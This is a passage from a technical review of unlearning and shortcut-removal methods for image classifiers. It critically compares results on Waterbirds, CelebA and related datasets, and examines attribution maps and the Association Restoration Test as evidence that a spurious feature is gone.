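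Some of the reported results are also inconsistent with the stated proportions. Kwon and colleagues say that their test sets contain equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images. For NegGrad on BAR, the two groups' accuracies are 30.35% and 12.30%, which would average 21.3% in a balanced set, but the reported average is 30.26%. The BAR average therefore seems to reflect almost entirely one group, as do most of the NICO++ figures. On Waterbirds, the training figures imply that 95% of the class was aligned, not the stated 99.5%.

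### Forgetting the bias instead of the class

To forget the waterbird class, the network has to stop classifying a waterbird on land as a waterbird, but to remove the background bias, it has to start doing so. Kwon and colleagues treat forgetting the background while keeping the bird as a failure, but it is the desired result for someone removing the shortcut. High accuracy on images where the bird and background conflict is therefore bad when the goal is to forget the class and good when the goal is to remove the bias.

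*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the second goal. It applies unlearning to CLIP on Waterbirds, but every image keeps its bird label, and the background is used only to divide the images into groups. Success is measured by the usual worst-group accuracy, so higher is better.

The two goals are easy to confuse when the forget set contains correctly labelled images. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* counts lower accuracy on the forget set as better unlearning. In its red-patch experiment on CIFAR-10, described earlier, accuracy on the patched birds fell from 99.8% to 14.1% after the network was retrained without them. But a network that ignored the patch would recognise these birds about as often as any others.

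The paper also measures two gaps between groups, such as images with and without the shortcut feature. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the network predicts a label for each group, and the equalised odds gap is the difference in error rates. Both are better suited to the goal of removing bias.

Besides the patch, the paper tests two shortcuts that vary in appearance. One is the bird's distance from the camera in CUB, the dataset that supplies the birds in Waterbirds. Distance can act as a shortcut there because some species mostly appear in distant shots. The other is the link between gender and smiling in CelebA. The table gives the percentage reductions in the demographic parity gap and the equalised odds gap, in that order, then test accuracy. A negative reduction means the gap grew. For the patch, the two reductions were equal.

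| Method | Distance, gaps | Distance, accuracy | Patch, gaps | Patch, accuracy | Gender, gaps | Gender, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 78.7 | – | 85.5 | – | 94.2 |
| Retraining | 95 / 52 | 63.0 | 83 | 75.7 | −30 / 2 | 92.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 94 / 42 | 64.4 | −9 | 78.3 | 97 / 98 | 50.9 |
| Small add-on | 89 / −11 | 57.5 | 30 | 79.0 | −12 / 19 | 88.3 |
| SCRUB | 92 / 9 | 45.7 | 22 | 84.7 | 58 / −71 | 91.0 |
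| FMD | 95 / 47 | 65.1 | −35 | 80.4 | – | – |

The paper concludes that gradient ascent suits spread-out biases like distance, while the small add-on suits localised ones like the patch. The approximate methods reduced the demographic parity gap much more for distance than for the patch, so the patch's constant appearance did not make it easier to remove here. But this comparison includes only one shortcut of each kind, and the two come from different datasets and tasks.

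Smaller gaps can also be misleading. Gradient ascent almost eliminated both gender gaps, but its accuracy of 50.9% on a yes-or-no question is close to chance, and guessing produces no gender gap. Gradient ascent still ranks first for CelebA on the paper's combined score.

FMD made the patch gap worse. The paper attributes this to editing only one side of the data, since masking the patch can make its absence a new sign of the class. SPIRE avoided this problem by editing both sides.

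### Hiding a feature and deleting every image that shows it

In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) try to remove a feature while keeping the images. In one experiment, a network classifies CelebA portraits as bald or not bald, and the feature to remove is whether the mouth is slightly open.

Their method uses two additional networks. An adversary, C, predicts the feature from an image, and a remover, E, edits each image x into a version x̂ that hides the feature. The remover minimises

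$$\beta\,\lvert x-\hat x\rvert + L(M(\hat x),y) - \lambda L(C(\hat x),f),$$

where M is the original classifier, y is the label and f says whether the feature is present. The three terms keep the edited image close to the original, preserve what the classifier needs, and make the adversary fail. The method alternates between training the remover and fine-tuning the classifier on the edited images. A second version, for features without labels, finds groups of units that respond to parts such as the mouth and blanks out the pixels that activate them.

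Xu and colleagues compare this with deletion. They deleted every portrait with an open mouth and fine-tuned on the rest. This did not reduce how accurately the feature could be predicted, and they suggest that the network could still learn about mouths from the closed ones. When they deleted the portraits with closed mouths too, no training images remained. That outcome follows from the design, but it illustrates a limit that also applies to Waterbirds. Every Waterbirds image has a background, so deletion can change how often each kind appears but cannot remove backgrounds from the data.

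The paper's own method kept accuracy on baldness almost unchanged while the adversary's accuracy fell. That fall is weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems, because the adversary's input is the edited images, not the classifier's activations. It shows that the remover has hidden the mouth, but doesn't show that the classifier has unlearned it. The adversary also stops training when unlearning begins, so a new one might still detect the feature in the edited images.

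The debiasing tests are more direct. In one, the classifier predicted whether a person's mouth was open, and gender predicted the answer in 89% of the training images. The gaps between men and women shrank during unlearning, and precision fell only slightly. Fine-tuning on the same data without the remover did not reduce the gaps.

### Editing one weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) treats the background as a "fictitious subclass" within the bird classes and removes it with a method designed to remove classes.

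They copy the trained network, replace the copy's last layer with one that predicts the background, and train only that layer. They then score each connection into the last layer by its activations and gradients, looking for one that matters a lot for the background and little for anything else. Finally, they go back to the original network and change the corresponding weight $w_j$ to

$$w_j' = -\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j},$$

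where w is the vector of all the weights for that class. This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. With weights (2, 1), for example, editing the first gives −(5 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1.

Changing the weight completely can be too strong, so they use a mixture, $r w_j' + (1-r)w_j$. They chose r = 13% for Waterbirds, which changes the weight in the example from 2 to 1.61.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, where the shortcut is using gender to predict hair colour. It rose from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, which contains cat and dog photographs with different surroundings in training and testing. The Waterbirds result is slightly above DFR's published 92.9%, but figures for the same method can differ by more than that between papers. Hakemi and colleagues list GroupDRO at 91.4%, while *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing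 through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists it at 86.5%.

The method needs images labelled by background to train the copy. It also needs group labels on some images to choose r, because this involves checking when a different group becomes the worst-performing one. The original training images don't need group labels.

Changing one weight per class can correct for thousands of different landscapes, even though the network still represents the background, as it does after DFR. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations before its last layer, and many of them probably carry some information about the background. Changing the weight on one activation can offset the combined effect of the others.

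The approach depends on finding a connection that is fairly specific to the feature. In a test on handwritten digits, Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to tell odd numbers from even ones and then removed each digit as a subclass. This worked for every digit except 3, possibly because 3 shares so many features with 8.

### Neurons that respond to the shortcut

Le and colleagues looked for individual neurons that encode only the shortcut. For each neuron before the last layer, they computed an attribution map and measured what share of the highlighted area lay on the shortcut feature. They averaged this share over 50 images to get a spurious score between 0 and 1.

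The clearest examples came from ISIC, where the shortcut is the coloured patch beside benign lesions. In a ResNet-18, some neurons scored above 0.7 and consistently responded to the patch, while others responded to the lesion. Many scored in between and responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. A vision transformer had no clear set of shortcut neurons, and its scores were lower, averaging 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 in the ResNet-18.

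This difference may partly come from how it was measured. A transformer can combine information from the whole image at every layer, so an attribution map may not show what a neuron represents. Comparing scores for the patch and the landscape is also unfair, because a neuron with no preference for either feature would score higher on whichever covers more of the image.

Removing the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with an inserted patch only from 37% to 40%. DFR raised it to 71%, though the average spurious score of the neurons it used hardly changed. On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82% in the ResNet-18 and from 66% to 86% in the transformer, again with little change in the score. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR changes how the network combines its neurons and does not eliminate the shortcut.

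The landscape varies more than the patch, but it was not consistently harder to correct with DFR. In the ResNet-18, DFR eliminated 54% of the worst group's errors for the patch and 67% for the landscape. In the transformer, it eliminated 71% for the patch and 59% for the landscape. This comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Cutting connections throughout the network reduced the spurious score more. A pruning method called PruSC raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 73% and reduced the average score from 0.40 to 0.18. But when Le and colleagues tried to isolate and remove the part of the network that encoded the patch, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, evidently because some of the same connections helped to recognise cancer.

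### Backgrounds in pretrained networks

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a similar mixture in networks that had never trained on Waterbirds (*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, 2023). They left the networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their final activations for Waterbirds images. The networks were a ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

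Keeping only the neurons that responded most to the bird improved the two convolutional networks but made DINOv2 worse. As in Le and colleagues' study, the transformer seemed to have no separate background neurons.

Darbinyan and colleagues then looked for combinations of neurons that separate the bird from the background. They trained a linear encoder to divide the activations into three parts, one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one that contains everything else. A penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the first two parts. They repeated images from the smaller groups during this training because bird and background would otherwise be correlated. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

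| Features given to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 activations | 60.2 |
| The 100 neurons most responsive to the bird | 67.7 |
| The encoder's bird part | 78.7 |
| The 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7 |
| All activations, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9 |

The last row estimates the best result this kind of classifier could reach, and the encoder came close to it. So the bird and the background share neurons in ResNet-50, but a linear transformation can largely separate them. This may be why methods that remove individual neurons work less well than methods that use combinations of neurons. The separation requires background labels and enough conflicting images to repeat.

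These networks learned to represent backgrounds from ImageNet, before they saw any Waterbirds images. Retraining from the same pretrained network, even on perfectly balanced data, would therefore not necessarily remove that ability. Waterbirds training mainly adds the association between landscape and bird, and Lu and Ji test separately whether that association can return after unlearning.

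## Attribution maps as evidence that a feature is gone

As evidence that a feature is gone, papers on unlearning often present an attribution map that highlights the feature before unlearning and another that does not highlight it afterward. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, compares maps for three images and takes sparser highlighting as a sign that the network relies less on the features it used before. Its maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

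Such a pair proves removal only if maps always highlight a feature the network uses and never highlight one it doesn't use, and neither condition holds reliably.

### Unlearning people in harbour footage

In *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024) used attribution maps to measure unlearning. They trained a network to count the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in thermal images of a harbour front. They then tried to make it stop counting people by subtracting the people from each image's label and training the network further on the new labels.

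They proposed two measures. *Heatmap Coverage* is the share of a map's total heat that lies on a given kind of object:

$$\mathrm{HC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_p H^j_p M^j_p}{\sum_p H^j_p},$$

where $H^j_p$ is the heat at pixel p of image j, and $M^j_p$ is 1 inside the boxes drawn around those objects and 0 elsewhere. *Attention Shift* compares the maps of the unlearned network (u) and the original one (o):

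$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{std}\left(H^j_u-H^j_o\right).$$

The standard deviation is over the pixels of the image.

Four methods started from the original network and trained it for three epochs on the new labels. Fine-tuning did nothing else. Before this training, "Prune" removed the 95% of weights with the smallest magnitude, "Reinit" reset those weights to random values, and "Confuse" added random noise to the convolutional weights. For comparison, the researchers trained a network from scratch on the new labels for ten epochs.

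| Network | Average counting error | Heat on people (%) | Heat on other objects (%) | Attention Shift (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 0.40 | 0.39 | – |
| Trained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| Prune | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Reinit | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| Confuse | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.49 |

The four methods have similar counting errors, but the heat on people in the attribution maps fell by 30% with fine-tuning and by 50% with Confuse. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that maps can reveal traces of people that don't show up in the counting error.

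The figures are hard to interpret, though. Even in the original network, more than 99% of the heat lay outside the boxes. A uniform map's Heatmap Coverage would equal the share of the image inside the boxes, so the metric means little without that share as a baseline. People ride bicycles, so heat on a bicycle can count as heat on a person. The network trained from scratch counted the remaining objects most accurately but had the least heat on them.

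Attention Shift doesn't measure direction, so it rises by the same amount whether heat moves away from people or away from bicycles. The network trained from scratch had the largest shift, which Pujol Vidal and colleagues take to mean that the other networks still attend partly to people. But that network also started from different random weights, which could change its maps regardless of how much it attends to people.

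Counting also differs from classification because the output is a single number, so a person in an image cannot be evidence for a wrong class. The original label was meant to include people, so they were not a shortcut. Pujol Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the maps reflect what matters to the network.

### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

The example of a copyright tag on horse photographs helped justify the use of attribution maps, but it didn't establish what the maps would have shown if the tag had not been a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark.

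They made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it did not help to tell the classes apart. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested all the networks on the same photographs, with and without the watermark.

The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. These networks scored 92% on confounded test images but 79% on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 89% on both.

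For each map, the researchers calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area W:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p\in W}a_p}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{p=1}^{D}a_p},$$

where $a_p$ is the absolute attribution at pixel p and D is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark gets twice the average importance. The table gives the mean for cat photographs with the watermark.

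| Attribution method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

A simple edge detector, which uses no network, scored 1.79 on the same photographs. Across all three kinds of training, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method. Whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied. Clark and colleagues conclude that maps mainly follow salience (how much something stands out in the image) rather than how informative it is about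 the class.

The last column is the most relevant to unlearning because removing every watermark from the data and retraining would produce a network like these. Its maps would highlight the watermark more than before, so anyone judging by the maps would conclude that retraining had failed.

The highlighting is partly justified, because the watermark did disturb these networks. Their AUROC fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images of each class had a watermark. The inserted patches disturbed Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier in a similar way. But a map of absolute values cannot show whether a watermark disturbs a network or serves as evidence for "dog", while a map that kept the signs might.

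The figure of 2% or 3% also probably understates how much the maps reflect the kind of training. It pools test images with and without the watermark, and the kind of training could hardly affect the score when there was no watermark to highlight. Among watermarked cats alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training would explain about a fifth of the variation for the αβ version, judging from the published means and standard errors. That is too little to judge a network from one map, but an average over hundreds of images could reveal the difference, given a reference network for comparison.

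### Bright marks, dark marks and missing marks

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The photographs contained the same information and the networks performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP and the ε version now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it.

The formula for Integrated Gradients helps to explain this:

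$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(b+t(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Here x is the image, f is the network's output and b is a baseline image, usually all zeros. With that baseline, a pixel with the value 0 gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it. In ordinary colour values black is 0, so a solid black date stamp could be a strong shortcut and still look unimportant on the map.

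Watermarks are usually pale with sharp edges so that they are visible on any photograph. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and a watermark that stays highlighted after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning failed. This criticism doesn't undermine Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about the horses, because they also tested the classifier on edited photographs.

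Attribution maps can also miss a feature that the network uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks that verifiably relied on a known artefact and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated reliance on an artefact that the network did not use.

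A map also cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. Bacha and George trained a network to recognise sheep by a pasted patch, and it then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause because the test image had no patch to highlight, but Bacha and George's method of tracing errors to training images could.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some kinds of explanation may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of networks that use a spurious signal with explanations of networks that don't. Someone with only one network cannot make this comparison.

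### Ranking regions over a whole dataset

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced OSCAR, a method that compares the network under test with two reference networks. One learns the same task from data in which the shortcut attribute is roughly balanced across the classes. The other learns to predict the attribute itself. In their experiment on CelebA portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is gender.

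For each network, OSCAR computes a map for every test image, divides it into regions, averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions. The median rank of each region over all images gives the network's profile. OSCAR then uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced network's profile can predict from the other two profiles, and correlates what remains:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_r e_{T,r}\,e_{A,r}}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_{T,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r e_{A,r}^2}},$$

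where $e_{T,r}$ and $e_{A,r}$ are the remainders in region r for the tested network and the attribute network. A high value means that the tested network favours the same regions as the gender network, beyond what the balanced network would lead one to expect. Regions that simply stand out should rank highly in all three networks, so the regression probably removes some of the effect that Clark and colleagues found.

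The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 when only 50 of 10,000 training portraits went against the link between gender and hair colour. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, where sex predicted fluid around the lungs, and 0.89 for brain scans, where sex predicted Alzheimer's disease. As Achara and colleagues raised the share of conflicting images to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits, while worst-group accuracy rose. A linear probe could still detect gender almost as well as before, so the profiles tracked the network's use of the shortcut better than the probe did.

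The significance tests need some caution because they shuffle the regions as if each were independent. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 starts from a 7×7 grid, which OSCAR enlarges and cuts into as many as 784 blocks, so neighbouring blocks share much of their information.

OSCAR could in principle compare a network before and after unlearning, but Achara and colleagues changed the training data and did not test unlearned networks. It is also unclear what correlation would show that the shortcut was gone, since the value became negative for faces. Anyone with enough balanced data to train the reference network could also consider using that network instead of unlearning.

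### When the feature moves

Ranking by region works best when the shortcut stays in one place. Suppose a map has 16 regions and a network relies on a date stamp that is always in the lower-right region. That region ranks first in every stamped image, so if most of the test images are stamped, its median rank is 1. If the stamp instead appears in a random region each time, it makes any given region rank first in only about one image in 16. The stamp then hardly changes the median ranks, even though the network relies on it just as much.

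A low co-occurrence rate can hide a fixed stamp in the same way. If only 20% of the test images have the stamp, the median mostly reflects the other 80%. Testing only on images with the stamp would solve this problem, but not the problem of a moving stamp.

Achara and colleagues say their method needs roughly aligned images. They cropped the portraits around the face and matched the brain scans to a standard atlas. Photographs of birds or street scenes have no such common layout. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead uses segmentation maps, which divide each image by its content, so attribution on grass can be added up across images wherever the grass is. The paper reports that this method finds shortcuts even when they appear in only a small fraction of images. Any bias in the attribution maps towards things that stand out would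 still affect the results.

### Changing the image and measuring the output

An attribution map can suggest which region to test, but showing that the network has stopped using the feature there requires an intervention. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) intervenes by masking or suppressing the regions that maps identify, then measures whether performance changes.

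Achara and colleagues did something similar inside the network, reducing the influence of regions linked to gender and increasing that of regions linked to hair. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 21% to 75% in a ResNet-50. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, accuracy averaged 21%, so the locations mattered. On X-rays, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%, and a second network got slightly worse. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because fluid around the lungs has no fixed position. The correction leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it suppresses the shortcut without unlearning it.

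For a feature that someone can edit, a paired test measures the effect directly. Let k be the class that the shortcut points to, and let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the same image with and without the feature. The average effect is

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_k(x_i^+)-p_k(x_i^-)\right],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class k. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, use this kind of difference to measure how much a network relies on a concept such as smiling. A second model finds the parts of the image that show the concept, and the method hides them with whichever of seven fillings, such as blur or plain white, removes the concept best. They then divide the average by its standard deviation across images, which helps to rank concepts but is less suitable for checking removal, because a tiny effect can score highly if it is about the same in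 every image.

A sound test would insert the feature into images of other classes, remove it from images that have it, and move it to new positions, before and after unlearning. It would also insert a neutral patch of the same size, because covering part of an image can change the prediction by itself. The best comparison is a network retrained without the shortcut, since even that network may react to an unfamiliar mark.

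For example, suppose a stamp makes the original network classify 600 of 1,000 horses as cows (the numbers are invented). After unlearning, the network classifies 40 of the stamped horses as cows, and 35 when a grey rectangle replaces the stamp. A retrained network classifies 45 of the stamped horses as cows. The stamp therefore no longer has a noticeable effect of its own, even if the map still highlights it. If the network still classified 300 stamped horses as cows after unlearning, then unlearning would have failed, even if the map did not highlight the stamp.

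Unlearning would also have failed if the stamp had no effect in its usual corner but still made the network predict "cow" when placed elsewhere. A correction that penalises attribution only inside a fixed mask could allow this. Accuracy on ordinary images also needs checking, since a network that classifies everything as a horse would pass the insertion test.

In the harbour images, the same test would involve replacing a person with the matching patch from an empty frame and checking whether the count changed. Sex in a chest X-ray cannot be edited out in a comparable way, because its signs may be spread over the whole image and may not be visible to a human reader. The evidence then has to come from accuracy in each group and from comparisons such as OSCAR's, which show that a network's maps resemble those of a sex classifier but not that sex changes the network's output.

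## Bringing a removed shortcut back: the Association Restoration Test

A paired test needs a feature that someone can cleanly add to or remove from an image, which rules out most landscapes. Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test (ART), from a July 2026 preprint, changes the network's activations instead of the image. It amplifies any remaining trace of the shortcut feature in the activations and checks whether the classifier goes back to making the mistakes that the shortcut caused.

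### How the test works

ART operates on the activations h(x) that feed the last layer. It needs images labelled with both class and attribute, such as bird type and background, and it compares images within one class. Waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land differ in background but not in bird type, whereas a comparison across all images would mix the two differences.

In its simplest form, the test first removes part of the variation that separates the classes:

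$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) - \rho\,(u\cdot h(x))\,u.$$

Here u is a direction of length one that separates landbirds from waterbirds, and ρ is 0.5 by default. The association direction for class y is the difference between the averages of the two attribute groups,

$$d_y = \mathbb{E}[\tilde h\mid y,a=1]-\mathbb{E}[\tilde h\mid y,a=0],$$

which becomes $v_y$ when scaled to length one. A filter drops directions that are weak or that too few images support. The test then amplifies each image's component c(x) along the direction for its class:

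$$h'(x) = h(x)+\beta\,c(x)\,v_y.$$

With the default β of 2, the component becomes three times as large. The network's last layer, with its weights unchanged, then classifies h′(x).

With two classes, the prediction depends on whether the score w·h + b is positive. Amplification adds β c(x)(w·v_y) to that score, so it cannot change the prediction if the last layer gives no weight to $v_y$, however large β is.

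Suppose the bird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score of a waterbird on land (the numbers are invented). In an uncorrected network, the land subtracts 3, so the total is −1 and the answer is wrong. After a partial correction, the land subtracts 1, so the total is 1 and the answer is right, but tripling the land's contribution brings the total back to −1. After a fuller correction, the land subtracts 0.2, and tripling that still leaves a total of 1.4, so the answer stays right.

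A probe might detect the land equally well in all three networks. A feature is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the activations, *used* if it affects the answers on ordinary images, and *restorable* if amplifying it brings back the shortcut's mistakes. The land is restorable in the partly corrected network because that network still uses it a little. So ART exposes an existing influence that the bird normally outweighs.

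### Accuracy and readability before restoration

Lu and Ji trained ResNet-50 networks with five random seeds on Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs. SpuCoDogs contains photographs of small and large dogs, and its shortcut is the indoor or outdoor setting. They tested GroupDRO, DFR, JTT and four unlearning methods adapted to associations: A-NegGrad+, A-SCRUB, A-SalUn and A-SSD. The original versions of these four methods, if applied to images of waterbirds on water, would penalise the network for recognising the bird as well as for using the water. The adapted versions aim to break only the link between the bird and the water.

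The reference is balanced retraining, which trains a network on data where the attribute does not predict the label. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 11.8% after ordinary training, 20.6% with A-SalUn, 38.9% with A-NegGrad+, 50.3% with balanced retraining and 81.3% with DFR. Balanced retraining may have done worse than DFR because the training set has so few waterbirds on land, regardless of how it is balanced. The adapted methods did much better on CelebA, where A-SalUn reached 82.8% and A-NegGrad+ 81.8%.

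These large differences in accuracy hardly showed up in the probes. Within a class, a linear probe could read the Waterbirds background with 85.0% accuracy before mitigation and 84.6% on average afterwards. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes tend to pick up other features that correlate with the one they are meant to detect. Probing within a class at least prevents the probe from using the type of bird to guess the background.

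The flat probe scores may be consistent with *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), which found that worst-group accuracy falls as a network's representations depend more on the shortcut attribute. That study measured the strength of the dependence, whereas the probe scores measure only how well a linear classifier can find the attribute. If a correction shrank all the variation along the background direction to a tenth of its size, a probe could use larger weights to predict the background as well as before.

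### What came back

The table shows the effect of restoration with β = 2, in percentage points. The first number is the loss in worst-group accuracy, and the second is the change in the rate of mistakes that agree with the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.3 / +35.9 | 22.8 / +17.2 | 31.4 / +32.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 3.0 / −7.0 | 2.7 / +9.8 | 2.2 / −10.0 |
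| GroupDRO | 8.7 / +17.6 | 23.7 / +12.3 | 10.8 / −4.3 |
| DFR | 9.2 / +38.2 | 24.5 / +15.6 | 11.4 / +15.6 |
| JTT | 7.1 / +18.0 | 26.8 / +18.4 | 11.4 / +11.3 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 28.2 / +37.0 | 35.7 / +19.0 | 36.2 / +34.4 |
| A-SCRUB | 19.9 / +38.4 | 32.8 / +19.8 | 45.8 / +44.4 |
| A-SalUn | 12.8 / +39.4 | 28.9 / +17.7 | 44.4 / +40.3 |
| A-SSD | 20.1 / +42.6 | 47.8 / +21.4 | 21.0 / +20.5 |

Balanced retraining was the most stable on every dataset, and the adapted unlearning methods usually lost the most accuracy. On Waterbirds, A-NegGrad+'s accuracy fell from 38.9% to 10.7%, slightly below the ordinary network's original 11.8%. On CelebA, A-SalUn's fell from 82.8% to 53.9%, so its high initial score gave little indication of how easily the shortcut could return.

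The losses are misleading when a network starts from a low accuracy. A-SalUn lost only 12.8 points on Waterbirds, but its accuracy started at only 20.6%. As a rough guide, Lu and Ji consider a shortcut clearly readable if the probe accuracy is above 70%, and substantially restored if the loss is above 15 points. They call a network with a readable shortcut and a small loss "functionally decoupled", meaning that the last layer no longer makes much use of the shortcut. By those thresholds A-SalUn would count as decoupled on Waterbirds, even though it plainly still relied on the background before any restoration.

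A small drop in accuracy doesn't make a network the better choice either. After restoration, DFR still got 72.1% of its worst Waterbirds group right, compared with 47.3% for balanced retraining.

On Waterbirds, shortcut mistakes rose about as much for DFR as for the adapted methods, which complicates the claim that DFR is less vulnerable. A rise of 38.2 points cannot be a share of all conflicting images, because at least 72.1% of every group was still classified correctly on average. If the rate is a share of the mistakes, the rise may reflect only a few images. Otherwise, the two figures are inconsistent. On CelebA, GroupDRO, DFR and JTT all lost slightly more accuracy than ordinary training did, so their advantage is clearest on SpuCoDogs.

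### Could the test create the shortcut it finds?

ART uses attribute labels to find the directions and true class labels to choose which one to apply to each image. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, warn that tests that guide the classifier with labelled examples may build a new decision region instead of finding an old one. This is less of a problem for ART because the last layer never changes, so the labels can only select a direction the layer already responds to.

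Lu and Ji also ran the test with predicted class labels instead of true ones. The average loss across the corrected networks fell from 16.5 to 13.2 points on Waterbirds, from 32.2 to 25.5 on CelebA and from 28.3 to 18.5 on SpuCoDogs. Using the true class therefore strengthens the effect but doesn't explain most of it. The test still requires attribute labels, so ART cannot detect a shortcut that nobody has labeled.

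A more serious concern is that tripling a component may produce activations that no real image would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such interventions often do this, including those that use differences between averages. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes moving activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie, whereas ART moves them in a straight line. A classifier that handles every real beach photograph well might therefore still fail when ART makes the beach component larger than any photograph would.

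The results for balanced retraining partly answer this objection. Networks retrained this way lost only two or three points under the same procedure, so amplifying the attribute direction does not break every classifier. However, the background may already shift their activations less, in which case tripling the component would also move them less. The loss also depends on β. On CelebA, it averaged 4.2 points at β = 0.25 and 32.2 at β = 2, so most of the effect appears only under strong amplification. Lu and Ji describe β = 2 as a stress test.

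The other controls replace the association direction with a different one. Random directions caused average losses of at most 0.1 points, but this is a weak control because a random direction in the space of a ResNet-50's 2,048 final activations is almost perpendicular to the one the last layer uses. A somewhat better control, shuffling the attribute labels before estimating the direction, caused losses of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

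The hardest comparison is with amplifying the direction that separates the classes. This lowered accuracy by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 24.0 on CelebA and 28.0 on SpuCoDogs, close to ART's own losses on two of the three datasets. But it changed the rate of shortcut mistakes by no more than 2.5 points, whereas ART raised that rate by 17.6 to 35.5 points. A loss of accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a shortcut has returned, and a rise in shortcut mistakes is a more specific sign. That sign is less clear on CelebA, where the rate rose by 9.8 points after balanced retraining and only slightly more, 12.3 points, with GroupDRO.

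ART's result also depends on ρ, which sets how much of the class direction it removes. On CelebA, the average loss was 38.7 points when ρ was 0 and 1.9 when ρ was 1. The loss must shrink somewhat as ρ rises, because a two-class last layer responds to only one direction, and removing the class direction, which is close to it, leaves little that can affect the answer. The default of 0.5 is a compromise, so the losses are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute measures of how much of the shortcut remains.

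A low loss has limits too. ART tests one linear change at one layer, and a different change might still bring the shortcut back.

### Retraining the last layer against restoration

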